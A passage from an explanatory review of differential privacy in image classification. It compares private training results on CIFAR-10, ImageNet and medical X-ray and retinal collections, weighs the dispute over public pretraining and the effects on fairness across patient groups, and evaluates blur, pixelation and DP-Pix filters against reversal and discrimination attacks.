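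One study trained a network of two million parameters on CIFAR-10, both without differential privacy (DP) and with it at ε = 8. The learning rate and momentum were tuned separately for each optimiser and batch size, and each run was repeated three times. Without DP, the Muon optimiser was best at every batch size. With DP, most of its advantage disappeared. DP-Muon still had the lowest average error score at every batch size except 10,000, but its lead exceeded the normal variation between runs only at the smallest and largest batch sizes, 64 and 25,000.

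Batch size mattered more than the optimiser. All three optimisers did best with batches of 5,000 to 10,000 under DP, compared with 256 or fewer without it. Gaponov and colleagues report test loss, a score that penalises confident mistakes more than hesitant ones, so their results don't convert into points of accuracy. DP-SGD may also have done slightly better with a higher learning rate, since its best rate was often the highest they tried. They mention other work that found large gains for private Muon with large batches, but their own experiment gives little reason to expect a new optimiser to close the gap on CIFAR-10.

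### Protecting the images but not their labels

In July 2026, *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger gain. It reports 82.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 for a network trained from scratch, compared with 56.4% for De and colleagues' 40-layer network. The same network reaches 92.35% without the noise, so the loss is 9.4 points. At ε = 4, the paper reports 88.17%.

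DP-SGD protects both the image and its label, while the new method treats the labels as public. That might suit a company whose product categories are not secret. Rao and colleagues suggest that it could also suit chest X-rays whose diagnoses are already in public registries. But the method does not protect the diagnosis, which may be what a patient most wants to hide.

The method puts the noise in a different place. A classifier's last layer gives a probability for each class, which can be written as a list g(x) for an image x. During training, the software replaces this list with a random one:

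$$\tilde p\sim\mathrm{Dir}\big(r\,g(x)+\alpha\big).$$

Dir is the Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of probabilities that add up to 1. The constant α, set to 3 in the experiments, is the same for every class. r controls how strongly the random list depends on the image, so a smaller r gives more privacy. The software then compares the random list with the true label and updates the network. Rao and colleagues prove that, on average, the noise shrinks the gradient at the last layer without changing its direction, and developers can compensate with larger steps. Training doesn't require clipping, so it takes roughly half as long as with DP-SGD.

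However, the privacy proof appears to have a gap. It assumes that everything after the random draw uses only the noisy probabilities. But training updates the network by working backwards through all the layers, and each layer's gradient also depends on that layer's input. For the first layer, the input is the original pixel values, to which the method adds no noise. Unless someone can repair the proof, the high accuracy at ε = 1 may partly result from weaker privacy protection than ε = 1 is supposed to guarantee.

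Mokhtari and colleagues warn that it is easy to make mistakes in differential privacy proofs. On their public leaderboard for private image classification, every new result is listed as unverified until someone reproduces it and checks the proof.

Even if the guarantee holds, comparing 82.96% with 56.4% overstates the improvement, because the networks are different and the fixed filters of Tramèr and Boneh had already reached 60.3% at ε = 1 with labels protected. The fairest comparison on CIFAR-10 is with an earlier method by Monir and Ghinita that also leaves labels public and uses the same type of network. It reached 78.37% at ε = 4, about 10 points less.

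### Starting from public photographs

Public pretraining raises accuracy more than any of these changes. A network that has already learned to recognise edges, textures and objects needs only modest adjustment to the private images. De and colleagues pretrained networks without DP, then adjusted them with DP-SGD. The table compares their results with and without pretraining. JFT is Google's internal collection of labelled web images, and Places-365 is a set of 1.8 million photographs of scenes such as kitchens and beaches.

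| Private images | Pretraining images | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Same design without DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 56.4% | 81.4% | Over 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 94.7% | 96.7% | Not reported |
| ImageNet | None | Not reported | 32.4% | Not reported |
| ImageNet | JFT, 4 billion images | 84.4% | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| Places-365 | JFT, 300 million images | Not reported | 55.1% | 57.0% |

On ImageNet, pretraining reduces the accuracy loss to 1.8 points at ε = 8 and 4.1 points at ε = 1, compared with the same pretrained network trained without privacy. Even at ε = 0.1, an extremely strong guarantee, the private model scored 77.6%. Pretraining also makes accuracy much less sensitive to the privacy budget. On CIFAR-10, tightening ε from 8 to 1 lowers accuracy by 25 points when training from scratch but by only 2 points after pretraining. Later work raised accuracy at ε = 1 to 96.7% on CIFAR-10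 and 86.8% on ImageNet.

For ImageNet, the developers adjusted only the network's final layer. This leaves far fewer parameters to receive noise but also limits what the network can learn. The Places-365 experiment shows both effects. When De and colleagues trained only the final layer, DP lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, from 54.5% to 54.4%. When they trained every layer, DP lowered it by 1.9 points, but the private model was still slightly more accurate than the private final-layer model, at 55.1%.

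The choice of pretraining images also affects accuracy. An earlier team pretrained on Places-365 and reached 47.8% on ImageNet at ε = 10. De and colleagues reached 75.4% at ε = 8 with a 50-layer network pretrained on 300 million JFT images. The two teams trained differently, so the images don't account for the whole difference. But in De and colleagues' tests, pretraining on 4 billion images instead of 300 million improved accuracy at every ε.

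### The dispute over public pretraining

Tramèr and colleagues question whether a model like this should be called private. DP protects only the images used in the second stage. The model can still memorise and reveal the web images it learned from in the first stage, and many of those show people who never agreed to this use. Someone may post a portrait on a work homepage without expecting it to train an image generator. Badly secured surveillance cameras can also put people's pictures online without their knowledge. ImageNet contains pictures of children and nudity.

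Tramèr and colleagues argue that training a model on a picture can cause further harm after the picture has been posted online. They compare the model to a person who gathers someone's scattered personal details and publishes them in one place, which does harm even if each detail was already public. They also worry that a leak from a supposedly private model would damage trust in differential privacy where organisations apply it to all of the data, as in a census.

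Their other main objection is that pretraining already covers much of what the scores measure. Every class in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet can already recognise cats and aeroplanes and mainly has to adapt to smaller pictures. The ImageNet experiments have a similar problem. De and colleagues removed near-duplicates of ImageNet pictures from JFT, but both collections still consist of similar web photographs. The experiment also treats ImageNet as the private set, although anyone can download it, and uses JFT, which belongs to Google, as the public one.

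The strongest evidence for this objection comes from models that never train on the private images, which amounts to ε = 0. CLIP scores 96.2% on CIFAR-10 this way, and another large pretrained model, BASIC-L, scores 85.7% on ImageNet. These scores are close to the best private results, although the models and their pretraining data differ. A loss of 1 or 2 points after pretraining may therefore be a poor measure of how well DP-SGD learns from private images, because pretraining left little to learn on these benchmarks.

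Supporters of pretraining can reply that people would build a private model this way in practice. Developers without privacy constraints already start from pretrained models, as Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge, and a hospital or company has no obvious reason to give up that advantage. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023), a review of DP in real-world use, presents public pretraining followed by private fine-tuning as an effective approach, and adds that the public images can be unlabelled or come from a different source than the private ones.

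This reply is convincing about usefulness, but it doesn't address the complaint about people in the web images. Using only images whose subjects have consented would address it, although Tramèr and colleagues say it is unclear whether a smaller, carefully chosen collection would work as well. They also point out that the best private ImageNet models had over 250 million parameters, and that models that large often run on a company's servers rather than a user's own device. Users would then have to upload their pictures, so better protection for people in the training set could reduce users' own privacy.

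Mokhtari, Tramèr, Kamath and colleagues propose reporting results separately for models with no pretraining and for those pretrained on ImageNet, a specified web collection, or any data. They keep CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as tests of training from scratch, where overlap with public images can't inflate the score and the accuracy without privacy protection is well known. They prefer to test pretrained models on medical images, partly because progress on CIFAR-10 often failed to carry over to such images.

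The CIFAR-10 experiments are useful for comparing training methods, because researchers can hold the network, the images and ε fixed and change one thing at a time. Their results don't reliably predict how accurate a private model will be on specialised images that rarely appear on the web.

### Synthetic images

Developers can avoid the objection about consent by pretraining on computer-generated patterns, which contain nobody's data, instead of photographs of people. Tang and colleagues (2023) pretrained on images produced by random processes, and Mokhtari and colleagues credit them with the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 among DP methods that use no public photographs.

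Synthetic images can also replace the private ones. A developer trains an image generator on the private photographs with DP, uses it to produce a new labelled collection, and trains an ordinary classifier on that collection. Any calculation on the output of a DP procedure keeps its guarantee, so the developer can share the synthetic images and train any number of classifiers on them, with any settings, without using more of the privacy budget. This avoids the privacy loss from tuning, which De and colleagues left out of their ε.

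The disadvantage is that the generator has to learn what whole images look like from noisy training, which is harder than learning to tell ten classes apart. Classifiers trained on its output can't learn any detail it fails to reproduce. Realistic-looking images can still lack details a classifier needs, so the relevant test is to train a classifier on the synthetic images, measure its accuracy on real ones, and compare that with the accuracy of a classifier trained directly with DP-SGD at the same ε. Gong and colleagues (2025) built DPImageBench to compare DP image generators under common conditions. Such conditions matter here, as on CIFAR-10, because differences in the network, the pretraining images or the tuning can easily be larger than the effect of the method itself.

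## Experiments with noisy training on medical diagnosis

Private training is harder on medical images than on everyday photographs because pretraining on web pictures helps less. CLIP does well on CIFAR-10 without training on its pictures. When Mokhtari and colleagues tested a large CLIP model on two medical tasks, also without training it on the images, its AUROC was only 59.1% on chest X-rays and 50.7%, close to guessing, on photographs of the retina. A diagnostic model therefore has to learn much more from the private images. The measured drop in AUROC from private training ranges from under 1 point to 35, and much of that variation comes from the starting network and the training method.

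### The same models on X-rays and retinas

The X-rays come from CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 images from 64,540 patients. The task is to detect five conditions, such as an enlarged heart. The retinal photographs come from EyePACS, which has 35,126 training images graded by severity of diabetic eye disease. Mokhtari and colleagues trained each model three times at each privacy level. The table gives the average AUROC for three of their designs.

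| Images | Model | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | ε = 8 | Without DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Wide-ResNet, pretrained on ImageNet | 78.46% | 79.40% | 80.98% | 82.62% | 87.62% |
| CheXpert | Wide-ResNet, no pretraining | 76.90% | 77.80% | 77.89% | 78.68% | 87.31% |
| CheXpert | CLIP with a small classifier on top | 80.63% | 81.80% | 82.25% | 82.27% | 82.28% |
| EyePACS | Wide-ResNet, pretrained on ImageNet | 69.34% | 79.21% | 79.84% | 80.78% | 83.61% |
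| EyePACS | Wide-ResNet, no pretraining | 55.45% | 56.53% | 57.14% | 57.65% | 61.97% |
| EyePACS | CLIP with a small classifier on top | 65.47% | 70.30% | 71.74% | 72.30% | 73.36% |

The pretrained Wide-ResNet, the type of network De and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, lost 5.0 points on CheXpert at ε = 8 and 9.2 at ε = 1 when all its layers were trained on the medical images. On EyePACS it lost 2.8 and 14.3 points at the same values of ε, and most of the 14.3-point loss appeared between ε = 3 and ε = 1. EyePACS has about a sixth as many training images as CheXpert, so the signal-to-noise calculation predicts a sharp fall at a small ε.

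Private training at ε = 8 lowered the CLIP model's score on CheXpert by only 0.01 points. But a hospital with no privacy constraint would choose the Wide-ResNet, which scores 87.62% without private training. The private CLIP model scores 5.4 points lower than that, about the same as the private Wide-ResNet.

Several techniques that worked on CIFAR-10 did little for medical images. At ε = 3, Mokhtari and colleagues applied De and colleagues' changes one after another to models built on fixed filters and on CLIP. Normalisation was the only change that helped most models on both collections. It raised the fixed-filter network from 57.1% to 66.4% on EyePACS and from 79.2% to 81.0% on CheXpert. Larger batches helped in 80% of the CheXpert experiments but not on EyePACS, where a fixed number of passes through a smaller collection left too few updates. Averaging over altered copies of each image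 added less than half a point for most models on CheXpert and nothing useful on EyePACS. Parameter averaging helped only occasionally. Pretraining on synthetic patterns, which had set a record on CIFAR-10, did worse than fixed filters on CheXpert but better on EyePACS.

### The same X-rays with better training

Mokhtari and colleagues fixed the batch size and the number of passes, so a developer could reach better scores than theirs. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) used a network designed to work without batch normalisation and pretrained on 14 million labelled photographs. On CheXpert it scored 89.97% without DP, 89.24% at ε = 8 and 86.34% at ε = 1. On MIMIC-CXR, another collection of 377,000 chest X-rays, it scored 81.14%, 79.53% and 76.40%. The loss at ε = 8 was 0.7 points on CheXpert and 1.6 on MIMIC-CXR.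 The best unprotected systems, which used more elaborate designs, scored 93.0% and 84.04%, which is 3.8 and 4.5 points above the ε = 8 scores.

In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) tested differential privacy on 112,120 chest X-rays, using a standard network pretrained on ImageNet. AUROC fell from 84% to 49% at ε = 0.84, no better than guessing. It was still only 51% at ε = 174,000, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. Since the model also failed without a meaningful guarantee, the guarantee can't have caused the collapse. They concluded that differential privacy was not suited to off-the-shelf use in health care. Their experiment supports that conclusion, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost after careful training.

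### A hospital archive and a small set of CT scans

Public collections have usually gone through some selection. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2024), whose chest X-ray results appeared earlier as an example, instead used images from two German hospitals. One set held 193,311 chest X-rays and the other 1,625 abdominal CT scans, of which 867 showed pancreatic cancer.

| ε | Chest X-rays (153,502 for training) | CT scans (975 for training) |
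|---|---|---|
| No DP | 89.71% | 99.70% |
| 7.89 (X-rays) or 8 (CT) | 87.36% | 99.28% |
| 4.71 | 86.93% | 98.31% |
| 2.04 | 85.80% | 97.49% |
| 1.06 | 84.98% | 95.58% |
| 0.54 | 84.00% | 92.60% |
| 0.29 | 83.13% | 86.84% |

At the loosest privacy budget, the CT model lost 0.4 points and the X-ray model lost 2.4. The CT loss was not statistically significant, though a small loss would be hard to detect with 325 test scans and three training runs. At ε = 0.29, the CT model lost more than the X-ray model, 12.9 points compared with 6.6. Moderate noise apparently does little harm on an easy task, even with few images, but a small dataset does little to offset heavy noise. The CT model's privacy guarantee was also weaker than the X-ray model's at the same ε, because its δ was 0.001 rather than 0.000006.

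The X-ray model also had the advantage of pretraining. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues first trained it without DP on 210,652 images from MIMIC-CXR, but they had no comparable network for the CT scans. Pretraining made little difference when they then trained the X-ray model without DP. When they trained it with DP, pretraining raised accuracy and reduced the privacy budget needed, and patient groups with few images seemed to benefit most.

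Each CT scan came from a different patient, so the privacy guarantee for the CT data covers whole patients. The X-ray guarantee covers only single images, and the budgets for a patient's images add up. For someone with four X-rays in the archive, a stated guarantee of ε = 7.89 weakens to about 32, and one of 0.29 weakens to about 1.2.

### What the starting network contributes

Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, compared five starting points for the same 49.5-million-parameter network. They trained it on five X-ray collections from four countries, totalling 591,884 images, to recognise four conditions and healthy chests. The table gives AUROC averaged over the five collections, with losses calculated before rounding.

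| Starting point | Without DP | ε ≤ 1 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 63.9% | 52.1% | 11.8 |
| ImageNet photographs with labels | 84.6% | 66.8% | 17.8 |
| 1.7 billion web images without labels | 85.7% | 73.2% | 12.5 |
| MIMIC-CXR X-rays, trained without DP | 87.1% | 82.1% | 5.1 |
| MIMIC-CXR X-rays, trained with DP | 84.4% | 77.2% | 7.3 |

Pretraining on X-rays instead of ImageNet improved performance by 2.6 points without differential privacy and by 15.3 points at ε ≤ 1. The gain was probably larger with privacy because a network already adapted to X-rays needs only small changes, so it depends less on the noisy updates.

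Tramèr and colleagues object that public pretraining leaves the people in the pretraining data unprotected. In the last row, DP also covered the pretraining X-rays, at ε = 7.93. This lowered AUROC by about 5 points compared with ordinary X-ray pretraining, but it was still 4 points higher than when starting from the web images.

Their other objection, that pretraining can leave little to learn, also applies here. The X-ray networks were pretrained on the same five labels, so they could already classify the images before private training began. In seven of the 100 private runs, the best model came from the first pass, and all seven runs had started from X-ray pretraining. Pretraining might help a hospital less if it is looking for a condition that no public dataset labels. The X-ray networks also used half the learning rate of the others under DP, so the starting point may not explain the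 whole difference. The randomly initialised network learned badly even without DP, so its 11.8-point loss is a poor guide to training from scratch.

Training fewer parameters also helped. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the pretrained network fixed and trains a small set of added parameters. For the network pretrained on X-rays, at ε ≤ 1, LoRA reduced the loss from 3.8 points to 1.8 on a Vietnamese collection and from 5.5 to 2.5 on CheXpert. It raised the ImageNet-pretrained network's score by 10 points on average, which means that much of that network's large loss came from training every layer with noise.

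### The size of the collection and the kind of task

The Vietnamese collection has only 12,000 training images, while the other four have between 78,000 and 138,000. At ε ≤ 1, the network pretrained on ImageNet lost 29 points on the Vietnamese collection and 13 to 17 on the others. When pretrained on X-rays instead, it lost only 3.8 points on the Vietnamese collection, the smallest loss of the five. A suitable starting network can therefore make up for a shortage of private images. Among the four larger collections, the loss didn't fall steadily as size increased, so the difficulty of the images and the quality of their labels probably matter too.

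The task can matter more than the number of images. In *Medical imaging deep learning with differential privacy*, Ziller, Usynin and colleagues (2021) trained one network to recognise pneumonia in children's chest X-rays and another to outline the liver in CT scans. The pneumonia model's AUROC fell from 96.0% to 84.8% at ε = 0.52, and to 88.2% at ε = 2.69. The liver model's Dice score fell only from 0.950 to 0.943, although its privacy guarantee was stricter (ε = 0.12, or 0.35 by a more cautious accounting method). Ziller and colleagues call the liver result unexpected and don't claim to know the cause. The liver model may have tolerated the noise better because an outline gives the network a label for every pixel, and because a healthy liver is large and always in roughly the same place. A small tumour might be much harder to outline under the same noise.

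Rao and colleagues report an accuracy loss of less than 5% at ε = 1 on DermaMNIST, a set of small pictures of skin lesions. Their method does not protect the diagnoses, and the apparent gap in its privacy proof affects this result too.

### Which patients lose most

In the 2024 study of German X-rays, accuracy tended to fall most for diagnoses that were hard rather than rare. It fell more than twice as much for congestion as for fluid around the right lung, although each appears in 3,275 test images. The correlation between accuracy loss and difficulty was only moderate (0.44), and with eight diagnoses it could be due to chance.

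Age groups show a similar pattern. Patients under 30 supplied fewer than 3% of the training images, but the model was most accurate for them at every privacy level. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues think younger patients' X-rays are easier to read because these patients have fewer other illnesses and can hold still in the right position. At ε = 0.29, AUROC fell by 5.2 points for patients under 30 and by 6.9 for those over 80, which widened the gap from 3.5 points to 5.2. The researchers conclude that DP largely did not amplify discrimination, but they base this on differences in accuracy, not AUROC.

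In 2019, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found clearer harm in work on everyday images and text, where DP-SGD could lower accuracy most for under-represented groups. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, an earlier version of their review, report that few medical studies check for this effect and that some of those find wider accuracy gaps between groups.

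Berrada and colleagues disagree that DP must widen the gaps between groups of patients. They trained 20 private and 20 ordinary models on MIMIC-CXR and compared results across groups defined by combinations of age, sex and race. At ε = 8, the gaps were no larger on average in the private models, though they varied more for small groups. They suggest that the wider gaps in earlier studies came from inaccurate private models rather than from DP itself.

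But low accuracy can also hide unfairness. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that the gaps between groups did not widen significantly by the usual measures, which they attributed to their private models being poor for everyone. They then used intensive-care records, rather than images, to estimate how much each training patient influenced each prediction. Under DP, the records of Black patients did much less to improve predictions for other Black patients. Gap measures were also misleading in the 2026 study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues. At ε ≤ 1, the network that started from random weights had the narrowest gap between age groups because it was close to guessing for all of them. The score of the worst-off group is more informative. It fell by 5.9 points for the network that started from X-rays and by 17.7 for the one that started from ImageNet.

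The X-ray start also kept the age gap fairly stable, at 3.9 points without DP and 4.4 with it. These experiments suggest that DP need not widen gaps much when the private model is accurate, but that weak private models can leave some patients far worse off. Part of any gap may come from the data rather than the noise. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that models trained on public X-rays without DP did best on patients aged 40 to 64.

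Age, sex and race may also be the wrong groups to compare. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a search for groups of similar cases in the results of a model trained without DP to detect enlarged hearts. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the groups it found, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by patient records, although the range was wider partly because the condition was more common in some groups than in others. If DP mainly harms accuracy on unusual images, as Feldman's theory predicts, a comparison by age and sex could easily miss the harm.

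### Moving a private model to another hospital

Hospitals often use models trained elsewhere. Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2023), in *Preserving privacy in domain transfer of medical AI models*, trained a model on each of five X-ray collections and tested it on the other four. Averaged over all 20 pairs, AUROC was about 77.3% without DP and 76.8% at ε ≈ 1. Moving to a new hospital lowered AUROC far more than DP did, by 6 to 18 points depending on the destination. The researchers suggest that noise keeps a model from fitting the peculiarities of its own hospital too closely. Losing those details matters less at other hospitals, where they don't help.

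The paper's title claims that privacy comes "at no performance costs", which is too strong. Each statistical test compared averages over only four training datasets, so it could have missed a loss of a point or two. AUROC for enlarged hearts fell from 83% to 81%, a statistically significant drop. Private training also took about ten times as long as non-private training.

The good result also depended on pretraining with MIMIC-CXR. In the 2026 study, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained on four collections at a time and tested on the fifth. At ε ≤ 1, the network pretrained on MIMIC-CXR X-rays averaged 76.5%, while the four pretrained networks averaged 78.5% to 80.3% without DP. The network pretrained on ImageNet averaged 62.9% at ε ≤ 1, a loss of at least 15 points. When the new hospital's images came mainly from intensive care, the network pretrained on X-rays scored 66.2%, slightly below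 the 67.4% of the one pretrained on ImageNet. MIMIC-CXR consists of X-rays from emergency patients, so resemblance to the new hospital's patients may matter as well as the type of scan.

### Several hospitals training together

Federated learning can give a model more images to train on, and adding differential privacy (DP) would provide the privacy guarantee it lacks. Researchers have tested the combination on several kinds of images. *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026) cites earlier work on tissue slides in which accuracy fell somewhat but stayed competitive. In *A federated multimodal deep learning framework for brain tumor classification using MRI*, accuracy was 95.9% without privacy measures and about 3 to 4% lower with DP.

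DP may not account for all of that difference. The same experiment tested secure aggregation, a form of encryption that hides each hospital's update and reveals only the sum of the updates. Encryption should barely change that sum, yet accuracy fell to 94.0%. Ordinary variation between training runs, or some detail of the software, could therefore explain much of the loss with DP.

The stated privacy guarantees are often too weak to mean much. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026), which covers brain MRI, tests fixed noise at ε from 100 to 2,000, and even an ε of 100 guarantees practically nothing. One difficulty is that each hospital adds its own noise before sending anything, which leaves more noise in the combined model than if a trusted server added it once.

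Poor accounting can also make ε look higher than it is. *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for Ultrasound Breast Cancer Classification* gives two estimates for each noise level, such as 30,250 and 270 for a noise multiplier of 2. Both match a calculation that treats each of about 12,500 steps as if it used all of a hospital's images. The moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues would include the extra privacy that comes from training on small random batches. The true ε could be much lower, so these estimates don't show how much privacy the hospitals gained for the accuracy they lost.

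### What AUROC leaves out

All these experiments used stored images, and most of them reported AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Diagnosis also requires a threshold, the score above which the model flags a finding. The 2026 study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also reports results at such a threshold. For the network pretrained on X-rays, the share of real findings it caught fell from 81.0% to 77.9% at ε ≤ 1, and the share of negative cases it correctly cleared fell from 78.1% to 72.1%. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 have the condition, that would mean about three more missed cases and 54 more false alarms.

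AUROC can also stay steady while more useful scores fall. In *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025), which used hospital records instead of images, DP left AUROC almost unchanged but lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many of the model's alarms are correct. For rare conditions, the share of correct alarms can decide whether doctors find the model usable.

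Even these scores don't measure harm. Three missed cases might be early cancers or minor findings that would have cleared up untreated, and a radiologist who also reads the scan might catch them. False alarms might lead to a second look or an unnecessary biopsy. The labels are also imperfect, since software extracted many of them from radiologists' reports. To learn whether a 2-point loss of AUROC injures anyone, researchers would have to follow patients whose doctors used either the private model or the ordinary one and compare the two groups.

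## Experiments that blur, pixelate or add noise to images

Developers can alter images before anyone trains on them or analyses them, instead of adding noise to a model's updates as private training does. This lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in some experiments, because only the faces changed, but by more than 50 points in others, where models trained on clear images were tested on blurred ones. Common filters also protect less than they seem to, because software can undo some of them and learn to recognise what is in the image despite others.

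### How the filters work

Gaussian blur replaces every pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, with the nearest counting most. A wider spread of weights makes a stronger blur. Because neighbouring averages overlap, blurring spreads detail out but leaves most of it in the picture. Without rounding, the calculation is reversible in principle.

Pixelation divides the image into square blocks and gives every pixel in a block the block's average value, so a block of 16 by 16 pixels goes from 256 values to one. Many different originals produce the same result, so nobody can calculate the real one from the pixelated image alone. But the coarse pattern of light and dark remains, and that can be enough to pick a person out of a short list.

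DP-Pix adds random noise to each block's average. Fan (2019), in *Differential Privacy for Image Publication*, defines its guarantee for any two images that differ in at most m pixels, whereas ordinary DP compares datasets that differ in one record. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so changing m pixels can shift the averages of b × b blocks by at most 255m/b² in total. Laplace noise hides that change if its scale is

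$$\frac{255\,m}{b^2\,\varepsilon}.$$

With Fan's default settings of b = 16, m = 16 and ε = 0.5, the scale is 255 × 16 / (256 × 0.5), or about 32, so each block becomes lighter or darker by about 32 grey levels on average. That is tolerable, but the guarantee covers only 16 pixels. The next table changes only m, using Fan's estimates of how many pixels the eyes and a pedestrian occupy.

| What the guarantee covers | m | Noise scale in grey levels |
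|---|---|---|
| Any 16 pixels | 16 | 32 |
| The eyes in a small portrait | about 120 | 239 |
| A pedestrian in a street scene | about 360 | 717 |
| A whole portrait of 92 by 112 pixels | 10,304 | about 20,500 |

Protecting the whole portrait takes far more noise because two portraits can differ in every block, and the noise has to hide all those differences at once. A noise scale of 32 gives the whole portrait a guarantee of ε ≈ 322, which is worthless.

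Fan tested the filters on photographs of 40 people, using a network trained on other photographs of the same people with the same filter applied. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. The network correctly identified the person in 96% of pixelated photographs and 89% of blurred ones. With DP-Pix, it was right 78% of the time at ε = 1, 44% at ε = 0.5 and 4% at ε = 0.1. The privacy guarantee doesn't cover the whole face, so the high rates are consistent with it.

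Larger blocks need less noise but remove more detail. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Differentially Private Image Obfuscation*, Reilly and Fan measured the effect on eye tracking, in which software finds the pupil and estimates gaze direction. With DP-Pix, the software detected the pupil with high confidence in only 43% to 47% of images, whether ε was 0.01 or 10, so pixelation rather than noise must have caused most of the damage.

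Another method, DP-SVD, adds noise to a few numbers that summarise the image's main patterns. At ε = 0.5, the software found the pupil in 79% of DP-SVD images, and its gaze estimates differed from those on clear images by 2.6 degrees, compared with 5.8 degrees for DP-Pix. But DP-SVD's guarantee is looser and weakens as two images become less alike, so the two methods don't give the same protection at the same ε.

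### Protecting a pixel, a picture or a group

A privacy guarantee can cover as little as one pixel. In *LDP-Slicing*, Cao, Li and He (2026) write each colour pixel as 24 binary digits and flip each digit with a probability that is lowest for the digits that affect brightness most. This preserves more information than choosing among all 256 possible values of a pixel, which at ε = 1 would keep the true value only about 1% of the time.

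However, the pixels' budgets add up, so an ε of 1 for each pixel guarantees practically nothing for the whole image. The paper also derives a limit on how well an attacker can tell whether two pictures show the same person, but the formula uses the ε for a single pixel. An attacker sees all the pixels, so the limit doesn't apply to whole faces.

Maris, Matsuda and Yasumoto (2023), in *Differentially Private Cross-camera Person Re-identification*, aimed to protect the whole image while still matching pedestrians across different street cameras. They pixelated each image, reduced its colours, added Laplace noise and trained the matching model on the results. With blocks of 2 by 2 pixels and a stated ε of 0.001, their better model ranked the right person first 78.6% of the time, compared with 97.7% without noise. With blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, adding noise lowered the score from 96.4% to 34.8%.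 The researchers also wanted to make the images less useful for purposes other than matching. A model that guessed pedestrians' gender scored 81.3% on the original images and 63.5% with the smaller blocks, not far above the 57% it would get by always answering "man".

The stated guarantee can't be right, though. At ε = 0.001, the noisy versions of any two images must be almost indistinguishable, so no model could match people much better than by chance. The scores also barely changed between ε = 0.001 and ε = 1,000. The noise probably didn't work as the formula requires. The experiment shows that models can still match people in heavily distorted images, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy image-level DP loses.

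Another privacy guarantee, k-anonymity, makes each published face indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. The k-Same method sorts faces into groups and replaces each face with its group's average, so a recognition system can identify the right person at most one time in k. According to the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026), this limit fails against an attacker with outside information, such as who was in the building that day. Smaller groups preserve more detail but increase the risk. Reducing the group size from ten to five doubles the maximum recognition rate from 10% to 20%.

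### Four filters on the same tasks

Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared blur, pixelation, DP-Pix and a plain black box in *Privacy Blur* (December 2025). For the accuracy tests, they altered only the faces in the training images. Their pixelation gave each face a single flat colour. Their DP-Pix divided the face into a grid of 4 by 4 blocks and added a little Gaussian noise, with no stated ε, so it is much weaker than Fan's version.

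They trained an ImageNet classifier, a CLIP-style model on 2.1 billion captioned web images, and models that detect objects, outline them or estimate body pose. The table gives the change in points compared with training on clear images.

| Task | Clear images | Blur | Pixelation | DP-Pix | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier | 75.85% | −0.87 | −0.49 | −0.52 | −0.76 |
| Web model on ImageNet | 64.83% | −0.48 | 0.00 | −0.16 | −0.45 |
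| Web model on CIFAR-10 | 92.10% | −1.13 | +0.80 | +0.89 | −0.36 |
| Web model on CIFAR-100 | 72.75% | −2.11 | −0.10 | −0.99 | −0.80 |
| Web model on traffic signs | 35.52% | +3.46 | −0.02 | +1.78 | −2.58 |
| Object detection (AP) | 38.6 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Object outlines (AP) | 35.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Body pose (AP) | 63.5 | −1.8 | −2.3 | −2.1 | −2.5 |

Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that, of the four filters, blur preserves the most accuracy and the least privacy, and that pixelation and DP-Pix protect privacy better but lower accuracy slightly more. Their figures only partly support the accuracy ranking. Blur did best on body pose, but it reduced accuracy the most on the ImageNet classifier and on three of the four tests of the web model. Most of the differences are also small enough to be chance. Blurring faces is very unlikely to help a model read traffic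 signs, so the gain of 3.46 points on that task suggests that scores vary by several points between training runs. It is safer to conclude that all four filters reduce accuracy only slightly when the task doesn't depend on faces, and somewhat more when it involves the body.

The evidence on privacy is much clearer. To avoid identifying real people, the researchers attacked images of digits and licence plates instead of faces. In the reversal attack, the attacker knows exactly which blurring software the publisher used and searches for a picture that would produce the published image when blurred the same way. The attacker then uses a model trained on clear images to try to read the result. In the discrimination attack, the attacker trains a new model on altered digits with known labels and uses it to read other altered digits without restoring them first.

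| Images and filter | Read as published | After reversal | Discrimination attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, light blur | 56.8% | 84.2% | 84.0% |
| House numbers, heavy blur | 29.6% | 55.4% | 72.0% |
| House numbers, pixelation (4 × 4 blocks) | 25.9% | 25.9% | 55.1% |
| House numbers, DP-Pix (4 × 4 blocks) | 21.1% | 25.9% | 49.2% |
| House numbers, one flat colour | 19.6% | 19.6% | 19.6% |
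| Handwriting, light blur | 47.8% | 79.8% | 97.6% |
| Handwriting, heavy blur | 12.9% | 58.8% | 95.8% |
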